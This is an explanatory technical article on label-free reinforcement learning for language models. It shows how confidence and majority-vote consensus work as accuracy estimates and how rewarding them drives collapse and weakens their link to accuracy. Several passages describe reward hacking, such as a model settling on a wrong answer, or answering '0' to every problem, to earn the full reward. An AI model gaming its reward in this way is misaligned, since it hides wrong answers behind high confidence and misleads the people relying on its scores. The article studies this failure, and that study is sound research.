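# What happens to confidence and consensus as signs of accuracy once a model is trained to maximize them

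## Confidence and consensus as accuracy estimates and as training rewards

A language model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Measuring it directly requires known correct answers, which are often unavailable because the questions are new or because experts would need too long to check the model's answers. People then use an accuracy signal, a quantity that they can compute without correct answers and that tends to rise and fall with accuracy. One common signal is the model's confidence, which is calculated from its output probabilities. Another is consensus, the agreement among the model's repeated answers to the same question.

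Since 2025 researchers have also used both quantities as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of the outputs that scored well. Neither needs an answer key, which makes both attractive as accuracy estimates and as rewards. But using the same quantity for both purposes can make the accuracy estimate unreliable. Suppose a team samples 16 answers to each of 1,000 unlabeled questions and finds that, on average, 60% of the answers to a question match the most frequent one. On earlier questions with known answers, this agreement rate was close to the model's accuracy, so the team estimates that the model is right about 60% of the time. The team then trains the model on the same questions, rewarding every answer that matches the most frequent one, and finds that agreement has risen to 95%. The model may have learned to solve most of the questions, or it may have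 learned to settle on one answer per question, right or wrong. Either could produce 95% agreement, so the team can't tell from agreement alone how accurate the model now is.

Training can make a model more accurate while making its agreement a worse estimate of that accuracy. For example, accuracy can rise from 50% to 70% while agreement rises from 50% to 99%. The concern here is the estimate, so gains in accuracy matter only where they are relevant to it.

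### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different answers. A complete sampled response is called a rollout.

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. For an image classifier, confidence is the highest probability it assigns to any class. If the classifier is right on 80% of the photographs where its confidence is 0.8, and its confidence matches its accuracy at every other level too, then its average confidence on a set of unlabeled photographs equals its accuracy on them. A related method uses an older, labeled set to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of inputs above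 it equals the accuracy on that set. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is then the estimate. This method tolerates a classifier that is consistently somewhat overconfident, because overconfidence raises the threshold too, but it assumes that the classifier is equally overconfident on the new data.

Agreement between models can indicate accuracy without using their probabilities. If two classifiers are trained on the same task from different random starting points, the share of inputs on which they disagree gives a rough estimate of how often each is wrong. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes a variant called AETTA, which measures disagreement by running a single classifier several times with dropout, randomly switching off parts of the network.

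For language models, the usual choice is consensus, the share of rollouts on a question that give the most frequent final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the practice of sampling many lines of reasoning and returning the most frequent answer, and reported that consistency among the samples correlates with accuracy. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement in place of correctness to fit a confidence score. The method checks whether each additional rollout matches the answer in question, then pools these yes-or-no results across many questions to fit a curve that estimates expected agreement from a score that takes little compute. The fitted score predicts agreement even where agreement differs from accuracy.

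Consensus can indicate accuracy because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so correct rollouts agree while incorrect ones scatter. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, two rollouts that make independent errors will seldom give the same number. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw this scatter in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. Before they trained it, the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions on the 2024 AIME. When errors are this dispersed, a model is unlikely to reach high consensus by chance.

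The case for confidence is looser. Models tend to spread their probability more widely on unfamiliar material, which is the reason Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) give in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* for choosing confidence as a reward. The correlation between confidence and accuracy also depends on which tokens are measured. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared many ways of selecting tokens in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* and found the strongest correlation in the last few, around the final answer. Confidence in the early tokens showed little relation to accuracy.

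This reasoning fails when a model's errors are no longer scattered across different answers. A misconception in its training data or a habit of picking a certain option can lead a model to give the same wrong answer every time, with high consensus. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often this happens in released models with no further training. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's gpt-4.1, on the AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The correlation between consensus and the correctness of the most frequent answer was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but never above 0.6. On GPQA, the largest model, gpt-4.1, had an average consensus of 0.89, but its most frequent answer was right on only 48% of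 the questions. On 28% of the questions, every participant who ran that model got a confidently wrong result, so sampling noise does not explain these errors.

The course runs did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 GPQA questions. Again, the larger model agreed with itself more than the mid-sized one (0.89 against 0.82), although their accuracy was identical. Shuffling the order of the options showed that part of the apparent confidence on GPQA was a preference for a position in the list. Agreement between models can also be a misleading sign of accuracy. In an exploratory check, smaller GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce. The gpt-4.1 models date from 2025 and newer ones may behave differently, but the audit is a useful baseline because it shows that consensus can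 be a poor estimate of accuracy even before models are trained to maximize it.

### Three jobs for one signal

An accuracy signal can work well for one purpose and badly for another. Suppose a model's consensus is 0.9 on five questions and 0.5 on five others. Its most frequent answer is right on four of the high-consensus questions and three of the low-consensus ones, so its accuracy is 0.7.

A set-level estimate is a single predicted accuracy for the whole set. Here the average consensus is 0.7, which equals the accuracy, so the set-level estimate is exactly right. This is enough for a team that only wants to know the model's overall accuracy on a new batch of questions.

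Calibration is the match between the stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. It matters to anyone who reads "90%" beside an individual answer. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the *n* questions into *B* bins by the value of the signal, takes the gap between accuracy and average signal in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of questions *n_b*:

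$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

In the example, the ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.10. The model is overconfident on half of the questions and underconfident on the other half, and these errors cancel in the average but not in the ECE.

Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a team that sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer depends on it. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher signal than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs. The right answer has higher consensus in 8 pairs, lower in 3 and the same in 10, so the AUROC is (8 + 10/2)/21,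 or 0.62. Some papers instead report a rank-biserial correlation, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

Now keep the same answers, and the same accuracy of 0.7, and change only the signal:

| Consensus on the ten questions | Average | Gap to accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.5 on five | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 on five, 0.97 on five | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
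| 1.0 on all ten | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Raising every value without changing their order ruins the set-level estimate and the calibration but does not affect discrimination. When accuracy is 70%, a constant 0.7 gives a perfect set-level estimate and a perfect ECE, but it cannot separate wrong answers from right ones. The last row shows saturation, where a signal is near its maximum on almost every question and fails at set-level estimation, calibration and discrimination.

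In Ding's result for gpt-4.1 on GPQA, consensus failed on all three counts. Average consensus exceeded accuracy by 41 points, the ECE was 0.41, and the rank correlation between consensus and correctness was only 0.20. The ECE can equal the overall gap only if consensus is never below accuracy in any bin, so the match here shows that the errors hardly cancelled. The mid-sized model, prompted to reason step by step, did better on each count, with a gap of 21 points, an ECE of 0.22 and a correlation of 0.38.

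### The same quantities as rewards

The usual recipe for training reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each rollout against a known correct answer or a test and pays 1 or 0. The label-free methods keep the rest of the recipe and replace the reward. Most of them rely on an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of *G* rollouts per question, gives each a reward *r_i*, and turns the reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

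$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other rollouts, while limiting how far one step can move the model.

Certainty rewards grow with the model's own confidence. Write *p_t* for the model's probability distribution at token *t*, *y_t* for the token that the software drew, *T* for the length of the response and *V* for the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues call their method Intuitor, and its only reward is self-certainty, the average divergence between a uniform distribution *U* over the vocabulary and the model's distribution:

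$$r_{\mathrm{SC}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\bigl(|V|\,p_t(v)\bigr)$$

It is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the model rules tokens out. Prabhudesai and colleagues reward negative entropy instead, in a method called RENT. Entropy measures the spread of the next-token probabilities and is low when the model is confident:

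$$r_{\mathrm{TE}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t),\qquad H(p_t)=-\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Up to a constant, negative entropy is the same divergence taken in the opposite direction, KL(*p_t* ‖ *U*).

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tried three ways of lowering entropy, one of which, EM-RL, is reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward. It has a version that uses the token entropies and another that uses the log-probability of the response the model actually produced. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, write the log-probability reward as an average, and add a fourth measure, probability disparity, which is the gap between the most likely token and the runner-up:

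$$r_{\mathrm{LP}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t),\qquad r_{\mathrm{PD}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(p_t^{(1)}-p_t^{(2)}\bigr)$$

where the superscripts mark the highest and second-highest probabilities. The division by *T* is more than bookkeeping. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give EM-RL's rewards as plain sums over tokens. Every term of those sums is zero or negative, so an extra token can only lower the reward, and a short response has an edge for being short.

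The four measures are all called confidence, but they do not always move together. For example, the two distributions below, over a toy vocabulary of four tokens, both assign the most likely token a probability of 0.7 but divide the remaining 0.3 differently among the other three.

| Measure (natural logarithms) | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 0.43 | 1.32 |
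| Negative entropy | −0.94 | −0.70 |
| Log-probability, if the top token is drawn | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Probability disparity | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The distribution on the right is three times as confident when measured by self-certainty, because two tokens have become nearly impossible, but less confident when measured by probability disparity, because a second token has become a serious alternative to the top one. Self-certainty gives heavy weight to the many tokens that the model would almost never choose. Because measures of confidence can disagree in this way, a result about one may not hold for another.

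The methods also differ in their setups. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with 7 rollouts per problem. Prabhudesai and colleagues mostly trained on the same benchmark questions they used to report accuracy, without using the answers. The exception was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Both groups assume that confidence and correctness are correlated before training. Yang and colleagues state explicitly that the base model must already put useful probability on good solutions, and that its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand.

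Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the method of Zuo and colleagues, rewards consensus. It trains on the unlabeled test questions themselves, with a majority-vote reward. From the final answers *a_1* to *a_G* in a group, the program finds the most frequent one and pays each rollout for matching it:

$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a],\qquad r_i=\mathbb{1}[a_i=\hat{a}]$$

"Majority voting" is a slightly inaccurate name, because the winning answer only needs to be the most frequent and may have far less than half the votes. Zhao and colleagues rightly call this rule plurality voting. The model's plurality answer is the final answer it is most likely to give, right or wrong. A vote among a few rollouts is a noisy estimate of that answer and can pick a different one. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 rollouts for the vote and train on 32 of them.

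### One training step on sixteen rollouts

In a hypothetical example, a model produces 16 rollouts for a question with a whole-number answer, and all 16 are used both for voting and for training. Seven give the answer 204, four give 210, two give 96, and one each gives 12, 48 and 600. Consensus is 7/16, or 0.44, and 204 wins the vote. The majority-vote reward is 1 for the seven rollouts that gave 204 and 0 for the other nine. The mean reward is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so GRPO gives each of the seven an advantage of +1.13 and each of the nine an advantage of −0.88. After the update, the model is more likely to write the kind of solution that leads to 204, and the next group of 16 will probably have a higher consensus.

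This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If the correct answer is 204, all 16 rewards match those from an answer key. If it is 210, the update makes the seven wrong rollouts that answered 204 more likely and the four correct ones less likely, and only the five rollouts with other answers get the right reward. If no rollout found the correct answer, nine of the 16 rewards match the answer key, but the update still makes seven wrong rollouts more likely.

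Zuo and colleagues attribute their method's success on hard questions to those deserved zeros. On the 2024 AIME, the vote initially picked the correct answer only 37% of the time, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. They call it a "Lucky Hit" when a wrong answer differs from a wrong label and so still gets the 0 it should. The 92% is less reassuring than it seems, because scattered errors produce many zeros. On the 63% of questions where the vote was wrong, every rollout with a reward of 1 was also wrong, and the update makes those rollouts more likely.

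A certainty reward does not depend on the final answers. Suppose the self-certainty scores of the same 16 rollouts average 24.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A rollout at 24.6 gets an advantage of +1.2 and one at 23.7 gets −0.6, so training can make one of two rollouts that both reached 204 more likely and the other less likely. Once all 16 rollouts agree, each earns a majority-vote reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and the question stops contributing to training. Self-certainty scores almost never tie, so a certainty reward keeps pushing confidence higher even then. If training goes far enough, either kind of reward can lead to collapse, where the model puts nearly all probability on one answer or one kind of output.

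GRPO compares rollouts only with others on the same question, whereas estimating accuracy requires comparing different questions. A signal might therefore rank the rollouts within each question well enough to serve as a reward but still be a poor guide to which questions the model gets right. Conversely, if confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is, it can be a good guide to which questions the model gets right but a poor reward.

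### When the estimate is also the target

Rewarding confidence has a precedent in computer vision. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) adapted image classifiers to unlabeled test images by minimizing the entropy of their predictions. Prabhudesai and colleagues name this as the closest earlier work to RENT. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. They also proposed using it to estimate, without labels, how far the test images had shifted from the training images, so their method minimized one of their own measures.

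Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is only a rule of thumb, so it doesn't specify how much a given reward will weaken a signal's link to accuracy, how soon, or which uses of the signal it will undermine. Yang and colleagues raise this concern about confidence rewards, warning that optimization can make them stop tracking correctness.

In an appendix on how to follow training without labels, Zuo and colleagues list entropy and the "majority ratio", their name for consensus, among the metrics that help choose the best checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training). The majority-vote reward pushes that same ratio up. The checkpoint with the highest ratio is therefore the one on which the reward has had the most effect, but it is the most accurate one only if consensus still tracks accuracy at that point.

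## Mathematical analysis of what maximizing the reward does to the signal

In a simple mathematical model of training, each question has its own adjustable answer probabilities. Under a majority-vote reward, consensus among rollouts rises toward 100% on every question, while the most frequent answer stays the same, whether it is right or wrong.

### The end point for one question

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state a proposition that gradient ascent on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the plurality answer to 1, and that if that answer is wrong, the model ends up giving a wrong answer every time while receiving the full reward. They call this reward hacking.

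Their proof uses a tabular policy, a stand-in for a language model that gives each possible answer its own adjustable score (a logit) and converts the scores into probabilities. Write *p\** for the probability of the plurality answer, *p_j* for the probabilities of the other answers and *η* for the learning rate. One small step of training changes the logarithm of *p\** by approximately

$$\Delta\ln p^{*}\approx\eta\,p^{*}\,\bigl\lVert\nabla\ln p^{*}\bigr\rVert^{2},\qquad \bigl\lVert\nabla\ln p^{*}\bigr\rVert^{2}=(1-p^{*})^{2}+\sum_{j}p_j^{2}$$

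The other answers get no reward, so they add no terms, and the remaining term is never negative. The probability of the plurality answer therefore keeps rising, and since it cannot exceed 1, Zhang and colleagues conclude that it converges to 1.

A quantity that rises and has an upper bound could settle below the bound, say at 0.8, so we still need to show that *p\** approaches 1. If *p\** had a limit *L* below 1, every step would add at least *η* times the starting value of *p\** times (1 − *L*)² to the logarithm, which would eventually exceed any bound. So the limit must be 1.

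The proof also assumes that every vote picks the model's most likely answer, which is a less harmless assumption. If a question has two possible answers and the more likely one has probability 0.55, a vote among 16 rollouts (with ties broken at random) picks the other answer 35% of the time. The average update still favors the more likely answer. When a fraction *s* of the group gives one answer, the update pushes toward the winner in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*). A 9–7 split therefore pushes equally hard in either direction, but it favors the more likely answer more often. However, a few unlucky early votes on a close question can lead training to the other answer, so the proposition describes the average course of training and not every run.

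### How consensus grows

Training may stop well before it reaches the end point, so the path matters too. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, model training as a continuous flow of the logits instead of separate steps. They mostly analyze an agreement reward, which gives each rollout a reward equal to the probability that another rollout gives the same answer. This is similar to the majority-vote reward but smoother, since a rollout with a moderately popular answer still gets some reward.

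Write *p_i* for the probability of answer *i* and *S* for the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two rollouts agree. Hwang and Hwang consider ordinary policy gradient and natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts each step for how strongly it changes the output probabilities. Under the natural version, the logit of answer *i* moves at the rate *p_i* − *S*, and the probabilities follow

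$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(p_i-S)$$

An answer gains probability only if its probability exceeds *S*. In the earlier example with 16 rollouts, *S* would be 0.28 if the answer shares were the model's true probabilities. The answer 204 would then gain probability, since it starts at 0.44. The answer 210 starts at 0.25, so it would lose probability from the start, even if it were correct.

For a question with two answers, let *p* be the probability of the leading one. Then

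$$p-S=p-p^{2}-(1-p)^{2}=(1-p)(2p-1)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The rate is zero at *p* = 1/2 and *p* = 1 and positive in between. An exact tie stays a tie, and any lead, however small, grows until the leading answer has all the probability. The equation has an exact solution. With *p*₀ for the starting value,

$$\frac{2p-1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=e^{t/2}\,\frac{2p_0-1}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

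Both sides increase with the lead, so training preserves the consensus ranking of questions trained separately for the same time. It doesn't preserve calibration, because *p* rises on every question while the plurality answer stays the same, and so does its chance of being right.

Ordinary policy gradient gives *dp/dt* = 2*p*²(1 − *p*)²(2*p* − 1). The ranking and the end points are the same, but the approach is much slower because the probability of the other answer shrinks roughly as 1/(2*t*) instead of exponentially. Consensus can therefore stay well below 100% for a long time, though it moves in the same direction throughout.

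A certainty reward leads to a similar place. Treat a whole response as a single choice and let the reward for answer *i* be its log-probability, ln *p_i*. Under natural policy gradient, the logits then grow in proportion to themselves, which gives

$$p_i(t)\;\propto\;p_i(0)^{\,e^{t}}$$

The result is identical to lowering the untrained model's sampling temperature from 1 to *e*^(−*t*). Lowering the temperature makes likely outputs even more likely to be sampled, without changing the model. If this raised agreement from 60% to 95%, the increase would not be evidence that the model had learned anything. The comparison is limited because real responses have hundreds or thousands of tokens, and training can raise their average confidence by changing the wording without changing the answer.

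### Four groups of questions

The following example shows how a model can improve while its accuracy signal fails. It uses four equally large groups of two-answer questions. In the untrained model, the plurality answer has a probability of 0.55 in the first group, 0.70 in the second, 0.85 in the third and 0.95 in the fourth. In each group, the share of questions on which the plurality answer is correct equals its probability, so the signal starts out perfectly calibrated. For now, consensus means the exact probability of the plurality answer, which could be estimated closely from a very large number of rollouts.

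The average consensus and the accuracy of the majority vote are both 76.25%. A single rollout is less accurate, at 68.4% over all four groups. In the 0.70 group, for example, it gives the plurality answer 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases, and it gives the other answer 30% of the time and is right in 30% of those, so its accuracy is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The AUROC of consensus is 0.73.

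Now each question trains separately under the two-answer equation:

| Training time *t* | 0.55 group | 0.70 group | 0.85 group | 0.95 group | Average consensus | Single-rollout accuracy | Exact AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 76.3% | 68.4% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 86.9% | 73.4% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 94.2% | 75.4% | 0.73 |
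| 8 | 0.992 | 0.9996 | 0.9999 | 0.99998 | 99.8% | 76.2% | 0.73 |
| Collapse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 76.25% | 0.50 |

The accuracy of the majority vote stays at 76.25% because no plurality answer changes. Single-rollout accuracy rises by almost eight points to reach that level, which helps anyone who samples one answer per question. Average consensus starts equal to majority-vote accuracy and ends almost 24 points above it, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.24. Most of the gain in single-rollout accuracy comes before *t* = 2. Between then and collapse, it rises by 2.9 points, while average consensus rises by 13.

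The AUROC column looks reassuring until the last row, but it uses exact probabilities, which a team can only estimate from votes. When *p* is 0.99, 85% of 16-rollout votes are unanimous. Estimated from 16 rollouts per question, the AUROC falls from 0.72 before training to 0.52 at *t* = 8, barely above chance. The ranking still exists at that point, but only in how rarely rollouts give the other answer, which is about one in 120 in the 0.55 group and one in 50,000 in the 0.95 group. Recovering the ranking would take thousands of rollouts per question.

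The protection is also weaker for questions with more than two answers, because an answer's growth then also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. Suppose one question has answers with probabilities 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, and another has a leading answer at 0.40 and six others at 0.10 each. The 0.40 answer gains probability almost four times as fast, because the remaining probability is split among six answers, and it soon overtakes the 0.45 answer. Whether this makes the ranking better or worse depends on whether the model's leading answers are more likely to be correct when the remaining probability is spread out.

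### Errors that more rollouts can and cannot remove

In the worked example the vote is wrong on 23.75% of questions, and no amount of sampling would help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this kind of error from the kind that sampling can reduce. Their analysis assumes two possible answers, an odd number *m* of rollouts and a model that stays fixed while it produces them. Let *B* be 1 if the plurality answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *V* be the probability that the vote picks something other than the plurality answer. The probability *U* that the vote is wrong is then

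$$U=B+(1-2B)\,V,\qquad V\le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^{2}}$$

where *ρ* is the probability that a single rollout is right. On a question with a right plurality answer, the vote is wrong only when sampling variation flips it. If the plurality answer is wrong, the vote is wrong unless sampling variation flips it, so variation helps there.

The bound on *V* falls exponentially as the number of rollouts grows, but slowly for close questions. Guaranteeing that fewer than 1% of votes miss the plurality answer requires about 60 rollouts if that answer has probability 0.70 and more than 900 if it has probability 0.55. The bound is conservative, so the number actually needed is lower. In the four-group example, a vote among 16 rollouts is right on 74.9% of questions before training. Sampling variation lowers accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, and wrong plurality answers lower it by the other 23.75.

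Wang and colleagues extend the split to training with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Here the vote decides which response is preferred. Their bound on the trained model's error includes a separate term for the share of questions where the plurality answer is wrong, and this term does not shrink with more rollouts or more training pairs. They also note that these questions generally cannot be identified without outside information, because a wrong answer with a large lead looks as reliable as a right one. Their method therefore uses agreement only to find questions where another sample might change the vote, and makes more cautious updates on them.

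Collapse has the same effect on the vote as unlimited rollouts. As *p* approaches 1, every group gives the same result, *V* goes to zero, and the only errors left are wrong plurality answers. This is why single-rollout accuracy in the table rises to the accuracy of the vote and stops there. It is also why high consensus late in training is weak evidence of accuracy, because another vote would give the same answer whether or not that answer is right.

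The formula is exact only when there are two possible answers. With more, a vote that differs from a wrong plurality answer can also be wrong, so sampling variation corrects the outcome on fewer questions than the formula implies. The formula also describes one update at a time, because training changes the model that produces the next votes.

### Exploration and its thresholds

One obvious remedy is to stop the model from collapsing. Researchers do this with exploration, an extra term in the reward or the training objective that keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang ask how strong the term must be. In their main case it pulls the answer probabilities toward a uniform distribution with strength *c*, and the result for *n* answers (three or more) depends on two boundaries:

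$$c_{\text{lower}}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad c_{\text{upper}}=\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$$

Below the lower boundary, the only stable outcomes have one dominant answer. From almost every starting point, with exceptions such as exact ties, that is the answer that led at the start. Above the upper boundary, every starting point ends at the uniform distribution. Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on the size of the initial lead. If the leading answer starts with probability *M* below 1/2 and the other answers are equally likely, the model avoids committing to one answer only if *c* exceeds *nM*(1 − *M*)/(*n* − 1). Preventing commitment therefore takes the least exploration early, when no answer has much of a lead.

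Hwang and Hwang study these regimes because they want to keep correct answers among the samples. Their formulas also give the consensus that each regime produces, which matters more for accuracy estimation. For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.278:

| Strength *c* | Consensus after long training, ten answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 on every question |
| 0.05 | 0.95 on every question |
| 0.233 | 0.70 if the leading answer began above 0.30, otherwise 0.10 |
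| 0.30 | 0.10 on every question |

(The 0.233 row assumes that the other nine answers start out equally likely.) A weak pull toward uniformity lowers the final consensus, so the model looks less overconfident, but the consensus is still the same for every question. The same is true of a strong pull. The final consensus differs between questions only when the pull is between the boundaries, and then only by whether the initial lead passed a threshold.

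With two answers, the boundaries coincide at 1/2 and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=(2p-1)\Bigl(p(1-p)-\frac{c}{2}\Bigr)$$

For *c* below 1/2, every question with a lead settles where *p*(1 − *p*) = *c*/2. In the four-group example, *c* = 0.362 would bring all four groups to a consensus of 0.7625. The average consensus would then equal the accuracy, but the AUROC would be 0.5. Choosing that value of *c* would require already knowing the accuracy.

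The majority-vote reward needs a stronger pull toward the starting model than the agreement reward. For ten answers and groups of 16, Hwang and Hwang compute boundaries of 0.363 and 0.766 for the majority-vote reward, against 0.0875 and 0.243 for the agreement reward. These figures apply to questions with one leading answer and equally likely others. TTRL includes a term that limits how far the model can move from its starting point, with a coefficient of 0.001. In a rough comparison, Hwang and Hwang place this far below the lower boundary, so ordinary TTRL should commit to its initial plurality answers. In their analysis, raising the sampling temperature changes only how quickly the model commits.

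The effect of an exploration bonus also depends on where it is added. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which shrinks as rollouts come to agree, so the division magnifies what remains of the reward. A bonus for rare answers added before the division is scaled along with the reward. In groups of *G* rollouts, it prevents collapse once its coefficient exceeds 1/ln(*G* − 1), which is 0.514 for groups of eight. A bonus added after the division needs a coefficient roughly two to three times as large.

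Hwang and Hwang tested this threshold with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 competition problems from MATH-500, using the labels to choose problems so that half of the model's initial plurality answers were wrong. They trained the model with a majority-vote reward on groups of eight full solutions. Among problems that did not start out nearly unanimous, 66% to 79% had collapsed after 200 steps without exploration, meaning that one answer made up at least 95% of the samples that contained an answer. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division kept the collapsed share below 2% in all six runs, while adding it after the division left the share between 62% and 77%.

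Accuracy followed the pattern of the worked example. Without the exploration bonus, the share of single rollouts that were correct rose from 35.4% to 48.1%, while the accuracy of the majority answer did not rise. Consensus therefore reached 95% or more on most problems, although the model was right only about half the time. The bonus prevented this, but it also blocked the concentration that had made single answers better, at least in this test, and single-rollout accuracy was only 36.5%. With the bonus, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it.

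The test covered only one model family and one set of problems, which Hwang and Hwang chose so that the vote would often be wrong. On a benchmark where nearly all plurality answers are right, the same collapse would do much less harm to the estimate, because 100% would be close to the truth. The experiment does support the mechanism. The threshold for collapse lay between 0.45 and 0.6 for a bonus before the division, where the theory predicts 0.514, and between 1.2 and 1.8 for a bonus after it, where the theory predicts 1.375 for a model that has not yet collapsed.

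Exploration of this sort cannot correct a wrong plurality answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that if the training rule treats all answers alike, the ranking of a question's answers by probability never changes. To move the right answer above a wrong one that ranks first, training needs information that distinguishes the two, such as the result from a program that checks answers.

### Questions that share parameters

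All of these derivations give each question its own logits. A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one question changes the probabilities on the others. Questions are therefore no longer guaranteed to keep their ranking or their initial plurality answers.

In a small example, a model answers five questions with options A and B, and training can change only a shared preference for A, which shifts the log-odds on all five questions equally. The model initially gives A with probability 0.70 on three questions, B with probability 0.80 on the fourth, and B with probability 0.55 on the fifth. The three A questions outweigh the other two, so the agreement reward raises the preference for A. Once the log-odds have shifted by 1, consensus on the fourth question has fallen from 0.80 to 0.60. The fifth question's plurality answer has switched from B to A, and its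 consensus has risen from 0.55 to 0.69. The fifth question now has more agreement than the fourth, though it began with less, and if B was correct on the fifth, training has made a right plurality answer wrong. With further training, the answers to all five questions converge on A.

Hwang and Hwang saw something similar in a language model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 ten-option questions with a single letter each, so they could compute the exact probability of every answer. They trained a small set of additional weights shared by all the questions. The model came to give the same letter for most questions, and the leading letter changed on some questions that had already collapsed, which cannot happen when questions train separately. If a model gave the same letter for every question, and correct letters were spread evenly over the ten options, it would have perfect consensus but be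 right about 10% of the time.

Even so, the predicted thresholds were fairly accurate in this test. Hwang and Hwang used the agreement reward and slowly increased exploration on a collapsed model. In four runs, the model moved away from its dominant answer at the predicted coefficient of 0.243 or within one measurement of it. At fixed coefficients, it did so earlier than predicted, which they suggest may be due to the shared parameters.

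Free-form answers allow a similar shortcut. Zhang and colleagues note that a model could answer "0" to every mathematics problem and earn the full majority-vote reward. In the tabular model, which treats each question separately, this could only happen on problems where 0 was already the most likely answer. With shared parameters, a habit that raises the reward on a few problems can spread to the rest, and some training runs have collapsed onto a single output. Shared parameters can also help, since learning a better method on one problem may raise accuracy on others. Because the tabular model leaves out both effects, it can't predict whether the majority vote will become more or less accurate.

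The other simplifications affect the timing of the result more than its direction. The flow follows the average gradient in very small steps, whereas real training takes noisy steps of finite size. Hwang and Hwang approximate GRPO's division, and in their simulations the approximation is accurate to within about 11% even near collapse. Their proof that networks share the tabular model's boundaries requires at least as many parameters as logits, so it doesn't extend to free-form answers, whose number has no limit.

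### Which Goodhart effect this is

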